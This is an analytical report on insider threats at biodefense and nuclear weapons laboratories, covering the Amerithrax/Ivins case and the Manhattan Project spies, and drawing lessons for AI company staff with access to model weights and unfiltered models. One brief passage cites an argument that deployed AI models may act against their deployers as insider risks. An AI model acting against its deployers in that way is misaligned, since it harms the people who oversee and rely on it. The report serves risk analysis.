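# Insider threat precedents from biodefense and nuclear weapons laboratories, and what they imply for AI company staff

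## What counts as an insider, and who had access

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to a place, a material or a computer system will use that access to do harm. Governments have worried about it most in workplaces where one person's misconduct could kill many people, especially laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and sites that design and build nuclear weapons. Only a few of the people who worked in these places spied, stole, sabotaged equipment or killed.

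AI companies have reason to study that record. Suppose a company trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and keeps it in-house for that reason. Outsiders would have to break in or get help from an insider to use it. Most of the people still able to misuse the model would then be the company's own staff and contractors, so the safety of keeping it in-house depends heavily on how dangerous insiders are.

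### Who is an insider

An insider is a person with authorized access to a facility, material, information or system. Contractors and guards count. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for countries with nuclear sites, also includes vendors, first responders and government inspectors, because they are sometimes allowed on site.

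The IAEA says insiders have three advantages over outsiders: access to the areas and equipment their work requires, authority to carry out operations and sometimes to direct other people, and knowledge of the site, which may include how its protection works. One of these can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters may rarely visit a plant but still be able to sign orders that move material. Insiders also have time to wait for a convenient day or spread an act over months.

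In *NC3 Insider Threats*, a paper on the systems that control nuclear weapons, Schouten (2019) notes that one group of researchers found 42 different definitions of "insider" and "insider threat". The disagreement that matters for counting insiders is whether the word covers everyone with access or only those who misuse it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The British government's authority on personnel security used a similar definition for many years. In 2023 it broadened this to anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources, and it now calls the risky minority "insider threats".

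The broad sense is better for judging how dangerous insiders are. The narrow sense makes every insider dangerous by definition and excludes the thousands of people who did their jobs without causing harm.

Former staff are hard to classify. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes people who used to have access. An engineer who resigned last month can no longer log in but still remembers how the system works. It seems most sensible to treat such people as former insiders and ask what they took or learned while they had access.

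Some recent writing also applies the word "insider" to AI systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that US agencies should treat the models they deploy as possible insider risks, because those models have authorized access to sensitive networks and may act against their deployers' wishes. That concern is real, but it is separate from the laboratory record, which is about people and is relevant to the staff of AI companies.

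### Four kinds of conduct

Insiders cause harm through deliberate violence or sabotage, theft or disclosure, reckless rule-breaking, and honest error. These have little in common except the access that makes them possible.

Dana is a technician at a laboratory that studies dangerous bacteria. Her badge opens the room with the freezer, and her login opens the inventory. She could use the bacteria to hurt people, or wreck the freezer to get back at a supervisor. She could pass a sample or research notes to a foreign government without anyone falling ill. She could skip a safety check because it takes an hour and nothing has ever gone wrong. Or she could follow every rule she knows and still put a tube in the wrong box because two labels look alike. All of these are possible because of the same badge and login, which the laboratory can't take away without stopping her from doing her job.

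A malicious insider knowingly uses access to cause harm or to betray the organization. This includes spies, saboteurs, and employees who leak secrets because they sincerely believe the public should have them. A reckless insider knowingly breaks rules or ignores an obvious risk without meaning to cause harm. Dana's mislabeled tube was a mistake, so she is neither malicious nor reckless.

Official definitions of insider threats differ slightly. CISA divides the threats into intentional and unintentional, and counts both negligence and accidents as unintentional. Someone who knowingly ignores a security policy is therefore in the same category as someone who mistypes an email address. This is too coarse for prevention, because a supervisor might notice and correct the first person's behavior, while preventing the second person's mistake takes better software or a colleague to check.

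Some cases involve both malice and error. The IAEA describes an "unwitting insider", whose error a malicious attacker exploits without the insider realizing it, for example by sending a disguised link for the insider to click. One person can also behave in more than one of these ways over a career. Schouten gives the example of Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins also committed safety violations, and eventually lost his access to the anthrax laboratory because of them.

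### Biodefense laboratories and nuclear weapons sites

Biodefense laboratories study the pathogens and toxins that an enemy might use as weapons, mostly to develop vaccines, treatments and tests. The US government regulates who may possess the most dangerous ones, which it calls select agents. They include the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola and smallpox viruses, and the toxin ricin. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps the register. Its annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered organizations at the end of that year, and 8,902 people approved to work with the agents, each of whom had passed an FBI records check.

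"Biodefense" is a loose name for this population. Academic institutions made up 36% of the registered organizations, state or local government bodies 29%, and federal agencies only 13%. Some of these laboratories diagnose patients, and the list of agents includes diseases of crops and livestock that pose little direct danger to people.

Approved workers therefore had very different levels of access. Just over half of the organizations (119) had registered for "Tier 1" agents, the program's label for those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties. Eight had laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. Approved workers at those eight are counted the same way in the total of 8,902 as approved workers who study bacterial wilt in plants.

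The nuclear weapons complex is larger and older than biodefense. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) describes eight main sites, which contractors run under the supervision of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are laboratories whose work includes designing nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Four more sites produce materials and components or assemble warheads, and the eighth is the former test site in Nevada. A definition of "insider" that left out contractors would therefore miss most of the people at Los Alamos.

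In its fiscal year 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy puts the workforce at these laboratories, plants and sites at about 60,000. At the end of the 1980s, more than 115,000 people worked at 14 facilities, according to a government estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. During the Cold War, the United States produced 1,045 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 103.4 metric tons of plutonium, the two key materials in nuclear weapons.

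These figures cover whole workforces, and many of the people in them presumably never came near a weapon or weapons material. Those who had sensitive access had different kinds. A physicist at Los Alamos might know secret details of a weapon's design, and could pass them to a foreign government, without ever touching plutonium. A worker at a production plant might handle weapons material every week and have the chance to steal some, while knowing little about design.

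Weapons material and dangerous machinery also exist outside the American weapons complex. The IAEA wrote its guidance for power plants, research reactors, and plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, where an insider might be able to take material or damage equipment and release radioactivity. Some of the best-documented thefts and acts of sabotage happened at sites like these in other countries, so the nuclear record includes civilian workers.

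### What AI company staff can reach

At an AI company the dangerous thing is software, and access to it comes in several forms.

Many AI company employees can use models that the public cannot. A company tests a new model before releasing it, and may hold it back for months or never release it. Meanwhile, its staff use the model to write code, run experiments and analyze results. A company's use of a model it built is called internal deployment, whether or not the public can also use that model. The models of most concern are research-grade AI, meaning models that can do a substantial share of a research team's work. A company has a strong incentive to give its researchers such a model as early as possible.

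A smaller group may use models without the usual protections. Companies train their public models to refuse certain requests, and some add a blocking classifier, a separate filter that stops the model's answer when it detects prohibited content such as help with biological weapons. Some employees have good reasons to work without that filter. For example, a team testing how much the model could help an attacker needs to see the answers the filter would stop. But anyone with this access can also question the model for other purposes, and would need to take only the answer out of the building.

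Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a set of files. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run it. A company can close an employee's account, read its logs or switch off a service it runs, but it has no such control over a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. A theft of weights resembles a theft of bacteria in that the owner still has the original and the thief can make more.

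Research code is the software a company uses to train, test and run its models, and staff who work on it usually know a good deal about the methods behind it. Stealing it is more like stealing a weapon design than a weapon, because the thief would still need computing power and skilled people to produce a model. Permission to edit the code creates a separate risk. An engineer who can change how a model trains, or how a blocking classifier works, could weaken a protection out of malice, to meet a deadline or by mistake, and all four of Dana's possibilities apply here too.

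Official guidance on insiders has only begun to address AI. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. An employee misusing a model the employer built is a different problem, and the laboratories have longer experience with that kind of problem.

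### Base rates, person-years and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined population. Before anyone reads a job applicant's file, the best guess at the applicant's risk of doing serious harm is how often people in similar jobs have done it. The file may then raise or lower that guess.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were behind the remaining thefts too, since nobody noticed the material disappear. The inference is reasonable, and the finding is a strong argument for monitoring insiders, but it isn't a base rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many people had access and how many of them stole, and Bunn and Sagan started from the thefts. Insiders could be responsible for every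 theft even if almost no insider ever steals anything, and Bunn and Sagan themselves call serious insider problems relatively rare.

Even the share of incidents caused by insiders varies by setting. Schouten cites a 1997 report by the Defense Department's inspector general that attributed 87% of detected intrusions into the department's computers to employees or others within the organization. He also cites a 2011 survey in which 58% of 607 respondents said that most attacks on their systems came from outside. He adds that outsiders commit most workplace killings.

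A base rate also needs a clearly defined event. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, which include both worker exposures and escapes past the primary containment barriers. Nobody fell ill from them. The program also received nine reports of lost agents and none of theft. The number of insider incidents that year is therefore in the hundreds if every release counts, and zero if only theft or illness does.

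A risk can also be unacceptable even when the rate is low. Schouten uses the common formula in which risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. A rate of theft that is trivial for a department store could be intolerable for a freezer of plague bacteria.

Analysts measure exposure in person-years to compare workplaces of different sizes and ages. A person-year is one person having access for one year, so ten people with access for one year count the same as one person with access for ten years. The 8,902 approvals at the end of 2024 are a count for a single day. Calculating a total in person-years would require a similar count for every year studied, but for much of the nuclear record, public figures give only the size of the workforce, not how many people had access to what.

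A reference class is the group of past cases from which someone takes a base rate, and usually more than one could apply. Dana is a laboratory technician, one of the smaller group approved to handle select agents, and perhaps one of the still smaller group who handle Tier 1 agents. A narrower class resembles her more closely but contains fewer people and incidents, so a single case can greatly change the estimate. An AI engineer with access to model weights belongs to none of these groups. The closest match might be a weapons designer who knows secrets, a plant worker who can reach material, or a scientist with a freezer key, and each would give a different starting estimate.

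## The 2001 anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The government blamed a scientist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory. If the government is right, this is the clearest case of a biodefense insider using a pathogen to kill. But the scientist died before trial, and outside reviewers later found that the government had overstated part of its evidence.

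### The letters and the first suspect

Anthrax is a disease caused by a bacterium whose hardy spores can infect a person through the skin or, much more dangerously, through the lungs. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes two rounds of mailings. Letters to NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and to the *New York Post* were postmarked September 18, a week after the September 11 attacks. Another probably went to American Media, a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, though nobody ever found it. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy were postmarked October 9.

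Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, died on October 5. Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, postal workers in Washington, and Kathy Nguyen, a hospital employee in New York, died later that month. The last to die was Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, whose mail had probably picked up spores from other letters. Another 17 people caught anthrax and survived. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail center in New Jersey stayed closed until 2005.

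The letters were dated September 11, 2001, and praised Allah. Al Mauroni, then a Pentagon analyst, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (2026) that many people suspected al Qaeda. But the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had found in nature only once, in Texas in 1981, and this suggested that they came from a laboratory. The Texas sample went to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and other laboratories got the strain from there. The FBI found that 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones had held it before the anthrax attacks.

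Within four months, the FBI had received Steven Hatfill's name from eight people. Hatfill, a researcher, had worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999. He had boasted to coworkers that he knew how to make an anthrax weapon, and had prepared presentations about an anthrax attack by mail. Two days before each mailing, he had refilled a prescription for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. By August 2002 the public knew he was under investigation.

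Investigators later concluded that Hatfill took the antibiotic at least partly for a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and that people in biodefense commonly used attack scenarios like his for training. The FBI ruled him out when it traced the spores to a flask at USAMRIID stored in an area he had never had access to. Hatfill sued the government for leaking confidential information about him. In June 2008 he received a settlement worth $4.6 million, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011).

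### Bruce Ivins

The flask belonged to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had joined USAMRIID in 1980 and spent his career there working on anthrax vaccines. He was one of the country's leading anthrax experts, and in the early months of the investigation he had examined the powder from the letters for the FBI.

Ivins drew some suspicion as early as 2004 but became the main suspect only after the genetic work pointed to his flask in 2007. That November, agents searched his house, cars and office. The Army then withdrew his access to the Ames strain, the Associated Press reported in *Panel*, and in March 2008 it barred him from all its laboratories because he had failed to report an accident promptly.

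On July 9, 2008, Ivins told a therapy group that he planned to kill coworkers and others who had wronged him. He was then held involuntarily in a psychiatric hospital. He died by suicide on July 29, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case on February 19, 2010, concluding that Ivins had sent the letters and acted alone.

The department never had to prove this in court. Its case was circumstantial, and investigators found no physical trace of Ivins on the letters. The envelopes had no fingerprints, the fibers stuck to them matched nothing that agents took in their searches, and none of the 1,014 sets of photocopier samples matched the copied notes inside.

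### The genetic link

When a technician grew spores from the letters, a small share of the colonies looked different from the rest. Scientists working for the FBI traced these differences to mutations and built tests for four of them. The FBI gathered 1,070 samples of the Ames strain from the laboratories it knew had the strain. Eight tested positive for all four mutations, and laboratory records connected them to one flask of spores in liquid, labeled RMR-1029. Ivins had put its contents together in 1997 and was its custodian.

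The Justice Department said this identified the flask "conclusively" as the parent of the letter spores. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the work at the FBI's request and disagreed. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations could have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The flask was also not the immediate source of the powder, since someone would first have had to grow more spores from it.

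The sample collection also had weaknesses. The FBI had asked laboratories to sample their own stocks, with instructions too loose to ensure that they all did it the same way. The committee could not confirm that the FBI had found every laboratory with the strain. The Associated Press (2011) quoted Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, as calling the evidence "not as definitive as stated". The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

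Three years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the genetic tests and the statistics in *Anthrax* (2014). It judged the tests generally valid, although one of the four contractors had skipped a key step in checking its own. The statistics were weaker because the FBI did not fully understand what conditions produce these mutations and had not measured the uncertainty of the match.

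If the four mutations are rare accidents, finding all of them together points strongly to one flask, but if ordinary laboratory growth tends to produce them, a second flask could carry the same set. Nobody had worked out how likely that was, so nobody could say how strongly the match counted against Ivins. The auditors took no position on the FBI's conclusion.

The Department of Justice responded to the 2011 review in *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, saying that the whole investigation had identified Ivins and that science alone rarely solves a case. That is fair but incomplete, because investigators also used the flask to narrow their search, and they cleared other people partly because those people lacked access to it. If the genetic link to the flask is wrong, some of those clearances are less secure, and so is the claim that Ivins was the only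 remaining suspect.

### Who could reach the flask

In September and October 2001, fourteen people, including Ivins, had access to the containment rooms where the flask was stored. The Department of Justice prefers this count because it thinks the sender was probably working with spores from the flask that fall. It bases this on the letters' references to September 11 and on the second batch of powder being better than the first.

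The larger count covers everyone who might have obtained some of the spores since 1997. It includes 131 people with access to those rooms and 246 with access to similar rooms in a second building, where small amounts occasionally stayed overnight before an experiment. Another 42 had entered the relevant laboratory at a Midwestern company to which Ivins had sent some of the spores, though fewer than 20 of them had the technical ability to work with the bacteria. The total is 419, but some people may be counted twice.

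The department says it investigated everyone in these groups and ruled out all but Ivins. Some lacked the skill, and others had never been alone in the laboratory long enough or had good reasons for the hours they kept. The Midwestern company billed its clients for every minute of laboratory time, and its staff worked side by side.

Two security reviews from 2002, one by a team from Sandia National Laboratories and the other by Army auditors, make the access records look less reliable. According to ProPublica's *Secret Reports*, which describes both reviews, the Sandia team reported that personnel lists at Fort Detrick omitted 213 USAMRIID employees and still included 80 people who had left. New hires could start work with dangerous pathogens before their background checks were complete. A tube of Ivins's spores had sat for weeks in a refrigerator in another building. The team also concluded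 that the laboratory was unlikely to notice the theft of a small amount of material.

Ivins's records also had gaps. Investigators found 14 withdrawals from the flask that he hadn't written down, and about 220 milliliters of the roughly one liter were unaccounted for in his log. Electronic entry records for the rooms began only in August 1998, ten months after he filled the flask, so investigators had to reconstruct the earlier period from notebooks and interviews.

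A Justice Department spokesman told ProPublica that the FBI had looked at everyone with card access and thoroughly investigated everyone with even "theoretical access". Key card records solve the problem of the messy staff lists, but they don't rule out a small theft in 1999 or 2000 by someone who then worked elsewhere. The counterargument, that the thief would also have needed a suitable place to work unnoticed, is plausible but hard to check.

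### Laboratory hours

The most striking evidence specific to Ivins is the record of his evening and weekend hours in the containment rooms. He spent less than nine hours there from January through July 2001, then about 11 in August, more than 31 in September, and about 16 in October. By December he was down to three. The September figure is roughly 25 times his monthly average for January through July.

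The timing is suspicious too. Ivins was alone in the rooms for more than two hours on each of the three evenings before the first mailing period began. He went in on eight evenings in a row before the second mailing period, and stayed about three hours or more on each of the last three. He told investigators that he went there to escape a difficult home life. The department found this unconvincing, partly because he had written in emails that September that things at home were improving.

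Journalists from the television program *Frontline*, ProPublica and the McClatchy newspapers reexamined this evidence in 2011. *The FBI Responds To "The Anthrax Files"* (Wiser and Detzel, 2011) summarizes their findings and the FBI's answers. The journalists agreed that Ivins's evening hours were above average before the mailings. But entry records showed that he often worked late in other laboratories and offices on the base, and colleagues said he was running animal experiments at the time. The FBI replied that he had not worked such long hours alone in the containment rooms before or after that period.

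The FBI's argument is stronger, because the flask and the equipment were in those rooms and Ivins's late nights elsewhere don't explain the change. The animal experiments explain only part of it. Ivins wrote notes on the health of some mice on the first five of the eight evenings, but checking on mice takes a few minutes, and there were no such notes for the three longest evenings.

Still, the hours show only that he had an opportunity. The National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating how long the work took or how much skill it required, and thought it could have taken anywhere from a few days to several months. The department therefore relied on the judgment of experts it consulted when it claimed that the hours fit the crime, and the council could not confirm that claim.

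### Conduct and motive

In April 2002, Ivins gave the FBI a sample that was supposed to come from his flask but did not contain the telltale mutations. The Justice Department treated this as an attempt to mislead investigators, while Ivins called it an innocent mistake.

The journalists found several facts that support Ivins. He had offered his spores for genetic testing in December 2001. His first sample, from February 2002, closely matched the letters, although the FBI had rejected it at the time because it came in the wrong kind of tube. Around the time of the disputed sample, he gave a colleague another one from the flask, and two years later he helped a colleague collect one as evidence for the FBI. The bureau answered that Ivins had submitted the incriminating samples before he realized the mutations might expose him, or that agents had seized them. This could explain the February sample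 but is less convincing for the later ones, since a man trying to hide the contents of his flask had little reason to share them with colleagues. The National Research Council also thought the department had overstated the genetic evidence that the disputed sample came from somewhere other than the flask.

Much of his other conduct looks suspicious. The week after the first search of his home, Ivins threw out a book about secret codes, and he went outside at about one in the morning to make sure the garbage truck had taken it. The department believed that the notes in the first letters contained a code like one in the book. Months after the attacks, he had tested his work area for anthrax without permission, found it, cleaned it up and told nobody in charge. He wrote himself an email listing 12 reasons why two former colleagues, his best friends, were probably guilty. When an acquaintance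 asked him about the attacks in 2008, he worried aloud that he might find out he had been involved.

A guilty man might do all of this, but so might an innocent man with serious mental illness who knew that the FBI suspected him, especially in the last year of his life. The cleanup in his laboratory is harder to explain this way because it happened long before he was a leading suspect, although an innocent man would also have had a reason to hide a spill.

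Some of the evidence about the mailing is specific to Ivins. The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside a building that housed the local chapter of Kappa Kappa Gamma. Ivins admitted to an obsession with the sorority dating back to college, and he sometimes drove for hours just to look at its houses. He also habitually mailed packages from distant post offices under false names. *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a post on Marcy Wheeler's blog emptywheel, objects that other chapters were much closer to his home. This isn't a strong objection, since someone mailing anthrax has good reason to do it far from home. The envelopes are weaker evidence. Their printing flaws most closely matched those of envelopes shipped to the post office in Frederick where Ivins rented a box, but many of his coworkers presumably bought their stamps in Frederick too.

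The Justice Department argued that Ivins was motivated by fear for his anthrax vaccine research, which faced criticism and possible cancellation. The government's interest in the vaccine revived after the attacks. But the company that made the country's only licensed anthrax vaccine also had much to gain, and the FBI investigated it for that reason. The motive makes the accusation against Ivins easier to believe, but it does little to distinguish him from other suspects.

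This evidence makes Ivins the most likely culprit. The unexplained evenings and the Princeton mailbox would be a remarkable coincidence if someone else had sent the letters. But a jury might have acquitted him because of doubts about the flask and the samples. Leahy, one of the intended victims, said in 2008 that he found the case inadequate. Several members of Congress wanted an outside review of the whole investigation, but the White House threatened in March 2010 to veto legislation requiring one.

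### What the behavioral panel found

In July 2009 Royce Lamberth, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorized the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's mental health. The panel's assignment, quoted in Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011), was to look for lessons that might help prevent future attacks. Its nine members were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials of the American Red Cross. One of the psychiatrists, Ronald Schouten, later wrote *NC3 Insider Threats*.

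Gregory Saathoff, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, proposed and chaired the panel. He was a longtime FBI consultant who had advised on the anthrax investigation. The FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses, though the members volunteered their time and Saathoff said no agency had altered their report. The panel also had hundreds of pages of medical records, beginning in 1978, that a court had unsealed after Ivins's death.

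The panel concluded that when USAMRIID hired Ivins, he already had a long history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from the security clearance he needed to work with anthrax. He left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired and signed waivers letting background investigators read his records. The investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or asked for the records.

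There were other warning signs. Ivins burgled sorority houses twice in the late 1970s and early 1980s. While working at the University of North Carolina, he stole a graduate student's laboratory notebook, which she needed for her doctorate. On a form in 1987, he put question marks beside some of the questions instead of answering them. In his last months at work, colleagues saw him deteriorating and noticed a black eye from a drunken fall, but they did not report it.

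Investigators also missed chances. The military granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, the year the FBI first suspected him. Agents did not question any of his current or former therapists until July 2008. After the attacks, a psychiatrist who had treated him in the 1970s and had not seen him for two decades immediately wondered whether he was responsible. NPR's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reports that the panel concluded the attacks could have been anticipated and prevented.

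Critics replied that the panel had assumed what it needed to show. emptywheel's *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire* (2011) points out that the panel claimed to have no predisposition about Ivins's guilt, yet started from the FBI's account of the flask and his skills, which the National Research Council had just questioned. The panel then attributed the attacks to his desire for revenge and recognition. Its public summary explained why he might resent Daschle, who had raised concerns about the anthrax vaccine, but not why he might resent Leahy. Valtin (2011), in *Psychologizing Bruce Ivins*, adds that the conclusions were difficult to assess because the summary left out more than 250 pages, including the detailed analysis.

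Saathoff acknowledged that people very close to Ivins believed he was innocent, and said this was because Ivins had hidden his obsessions from them. That may well be true, but by that reasoning no friend's testimony could count in his favor, because a friend's good opinion of him would be taken as evidence that he had hidden his obsessions well.

The other criticism is that the panel judged the warning signs with hindsight. Question marks on a 1987 form may have looked like carelessness at the time, even if they look sinister now that the person who wrote them has been accused of murder. The FBI's list of people it investigated includes two it cleared: a researcher whose odd behavior led a former colleague to call the bureau, and a scientist who had supposedly wanted revenge on a former employer and whose coworkers had raised concerns. The panel's defenders can reply that it never claimed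 to have a profile for spotting bioterrorists, and Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that none of the panel's members believed such a profile exists.

These criticisms affect some of the panel's conclusions more than others. Its account of why Ivins sent the letters depends on the evidence that he sent them. Its finding that officials failed to follow up on his psychiatric history rests on forms and medical records, and would be true even if he was innocent. Burglary and the theft of a colleague's research would also have been serious enough to matter to an employer before the letters were sent.

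### If Ivins was guilty, and if he wasn't

If Ivins sent the letters, then a senior scientist acting alone used his ordinary access to kill five people. He had all the advantages that the IAEA attributes to insiders. He could enter the rooms at night, he controlled the flask and its paperwork, and he knew more about anthrax than almost anyone who might have checked his work. He could also advise the people looking for the killer. They took more than five years to trace the spores to his flask, and he kept his access to anthrax for most of that time. If he was guilty, a background investigator who called his psychiatrist in 1980 might have prevented the attacks.

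If the culprit was a different insider, the danger from people with legitimate access is just as real, and the failure of detection is worse, because the killer would have escaped a seven-year investigation and may have gone on working with pathogens. But the lesson about screening would change, because rejecting Ivins in 1980 would not have stopped someone else. His psychiatric records would still be evidence of poor vetting, but they would have no connection to the deaths.

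It's also possible that no insider was involved. The best-known lead pointing to an outsider comes from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly tried to develop anthrax. Some samples from the site showed traces of Ames DNA, but the results were inconsistent and nobody could grow live anthrax from the samples. The National Research Council saw only limited information about them and asked for a fuller review that included classified material. An outsider would still have needed to get the strain, and every known source was a laboratory. An outsider is therefore less likely than an insider, unless the outsider broke into a laboratory or got the strain from one the FBI didn't know about.

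Even then, the security problems at Fort Detrick and the failure to vet Ivins were real, and the Army introduced stricter controls in 2003. But the case would no longer show that a biodefense insider had killed anyone. His threats in July 2008 would not replace that evidence, since he made them after he had lost his access to anthrax and while he was facing prosecution.

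## Espionage at nuclear weapons laboratories

Insiders at nuclear weapons laboratories have done their greatest known harm by giving secrets to foreign governments. The most famous cases come from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Britain was a partner in the project, but the Soviet Union, also an ally, was not. At least five people with authorized access passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Four worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, and the fifth worked at sites in Tennessee and Ohio.

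These spies' guilt is much less in doubt than Bruce Ivins's. Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass confessed, decoded Soviet messages exposed Theodore Hall, and Russia's president publicly honored George Koval. The case against Oscar Seborer rests on an FBI informant and notes from Soviet archives, which closely agree.

### The four spies at Los Alamos

Fuchs had by far the best access. He was a German physicist who fled to Britain, worked on its bomb program, and came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), a history written at Los Alamos, describes him as a senior theorist who could attend technical meetings across the laboratory and knew something about the work of every major part of it. He had also helped design a uranium enrichment plant, and very few people knew as much as he did about both the bomb and the material that went into it.

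Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of implosion, the method used to detonate a plutonium bomb, and a sketch of the American weapon. His motive was political. As a communist student in Germany he had risked his life opposing the Nazis, and in Britain in 1941 he offered his help to Soviet intelligence. British security officers had an old German report that he was a communist but gave it little weight, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe.

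Klaus Fuchs's colleagues suspected nothing. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes his later confession, in which he described dividing his mind into two compartments, one for friendships and one that stopped him when he came close to giving himself away. He called this "a controlled schizophrenia". Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, stressed afterwards how hard Fuchs had worked for everyone, including the Russians. According to The New York Review of Books, codebreakers working through old Soviet cables found a report by Fuchs on the Los Alamos project, and by mid-1949 the American and British governments suspected him. He confessed in January 1950 and spent more than nine years in a British prison.

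Hall was a 19-year-old junior physicist working on the plutonium bomb when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He approached the Soviets himself while on leave in New York in 1944. In the 1990s he explained that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb. Wellerstein is wary of this explanation because it came half a century later, and suspects that a brilliant teenager's confidence in his own judgment played a large part in the decision.

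By the 1950s, the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done, but it never had enough evidence for a strong case. Harry Gold, the courier who collected material from Fuchs and Greenglass, talked freely after his arrest, but Hall had used a different courier. The decoded cables that pointed to Hall stayed secret until 1995. He came close to admitting to the espionage in 1997 and died two years later without being charged.

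Greenglass was an Army machinist who knew the shapes of the explosive charges in the plutonium bomb because he worked on them. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through Greenglass's wife. Greenglass gave the Soviets sketches and a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. Gold led the FBI to him in June 1950, and he testified against Rosenberg and his sister Ethel. The government executed both in 1953.

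Seborer's case took much longer to emerge. Klehr and Haynes (2019) reconstructed it from FBI files in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. Seborer, an Army technician with some training in electrical engineering, worked at Los Alamos from December 1944 until 1946. He came from a family of communists. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer and friend of his eldest brother, ran a small spy ring that included Seborer and two of his brothers.

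Nobody has established what Seborer gave away. Needleman told a fellow communist, who was secretly working for the FBI, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But a Soviet intelligence message from 1947 described Seborer's group as having "hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have supplied information to a different Soviet agency earlier in the war, and they think a medal he received in Moscow in 1964 shows that he contributed something of value.

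The *New York Times* argued in 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other three spies. Carr disagrees because Seborer worked mainly on the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators, and would have known nothing about making plutonium and little about weapons physics. He ranks Seborer with Greenglass, well below Fuchs. Carr's assessment is more convincing than the newspaper's, though it depends partly on what Seborer was allowed to see. When the FBI asked in 1956 whether safes had stood open during working hours, a laboratory official confirmed that they could, provided someone with authorized access was watching the contents.

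### George Koval

Koval was a Soviet intelligence officer before he became an insider. He was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, trained him and sent him back to the United States in 1940. According to a CIA-published review of his biography (2021), his original assignment was to collect research on chemical and biological weapons. Then the US Army drafted him, noticed his technical ability and, in August 1944, sent him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium.

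The historian Robert Norris, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, calls this "just a lucky hit for the GRU". Koval's job was to monitor radiation, which gave him a top-secret clearance and a reason to go almost anywhere on the site. In June 1945 he moved to a similar job in Dayton, Ohio, where workers produced polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He had lied to the Army about his family and his past, and nobody checked his background carefully. After the war his Dayton employer offered to keep him on, but he declined, probably because he expected a stricter investigation. He left the country in 1948.

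Koval reported on the layout of the plants and on the production of plutonium and polonium. In 2007 the Russian defense ministry's newspaper credited him with the "recipe" for the device that set off the first Soviet bomb. The newspaper was celebrating a posthumous award to Koval, a military spy, so it had reason to overstate his contribution. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, claims only that Koval helped the Soviets see how the polonium at Oak Ridge was connected to the weapon at Los Alamos.

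### What wartime security caught and missed

The Manhattan Project had a large security force, whose agents read mail, listened to telephone calls and posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. The Army's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists post *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, records more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion, more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage.

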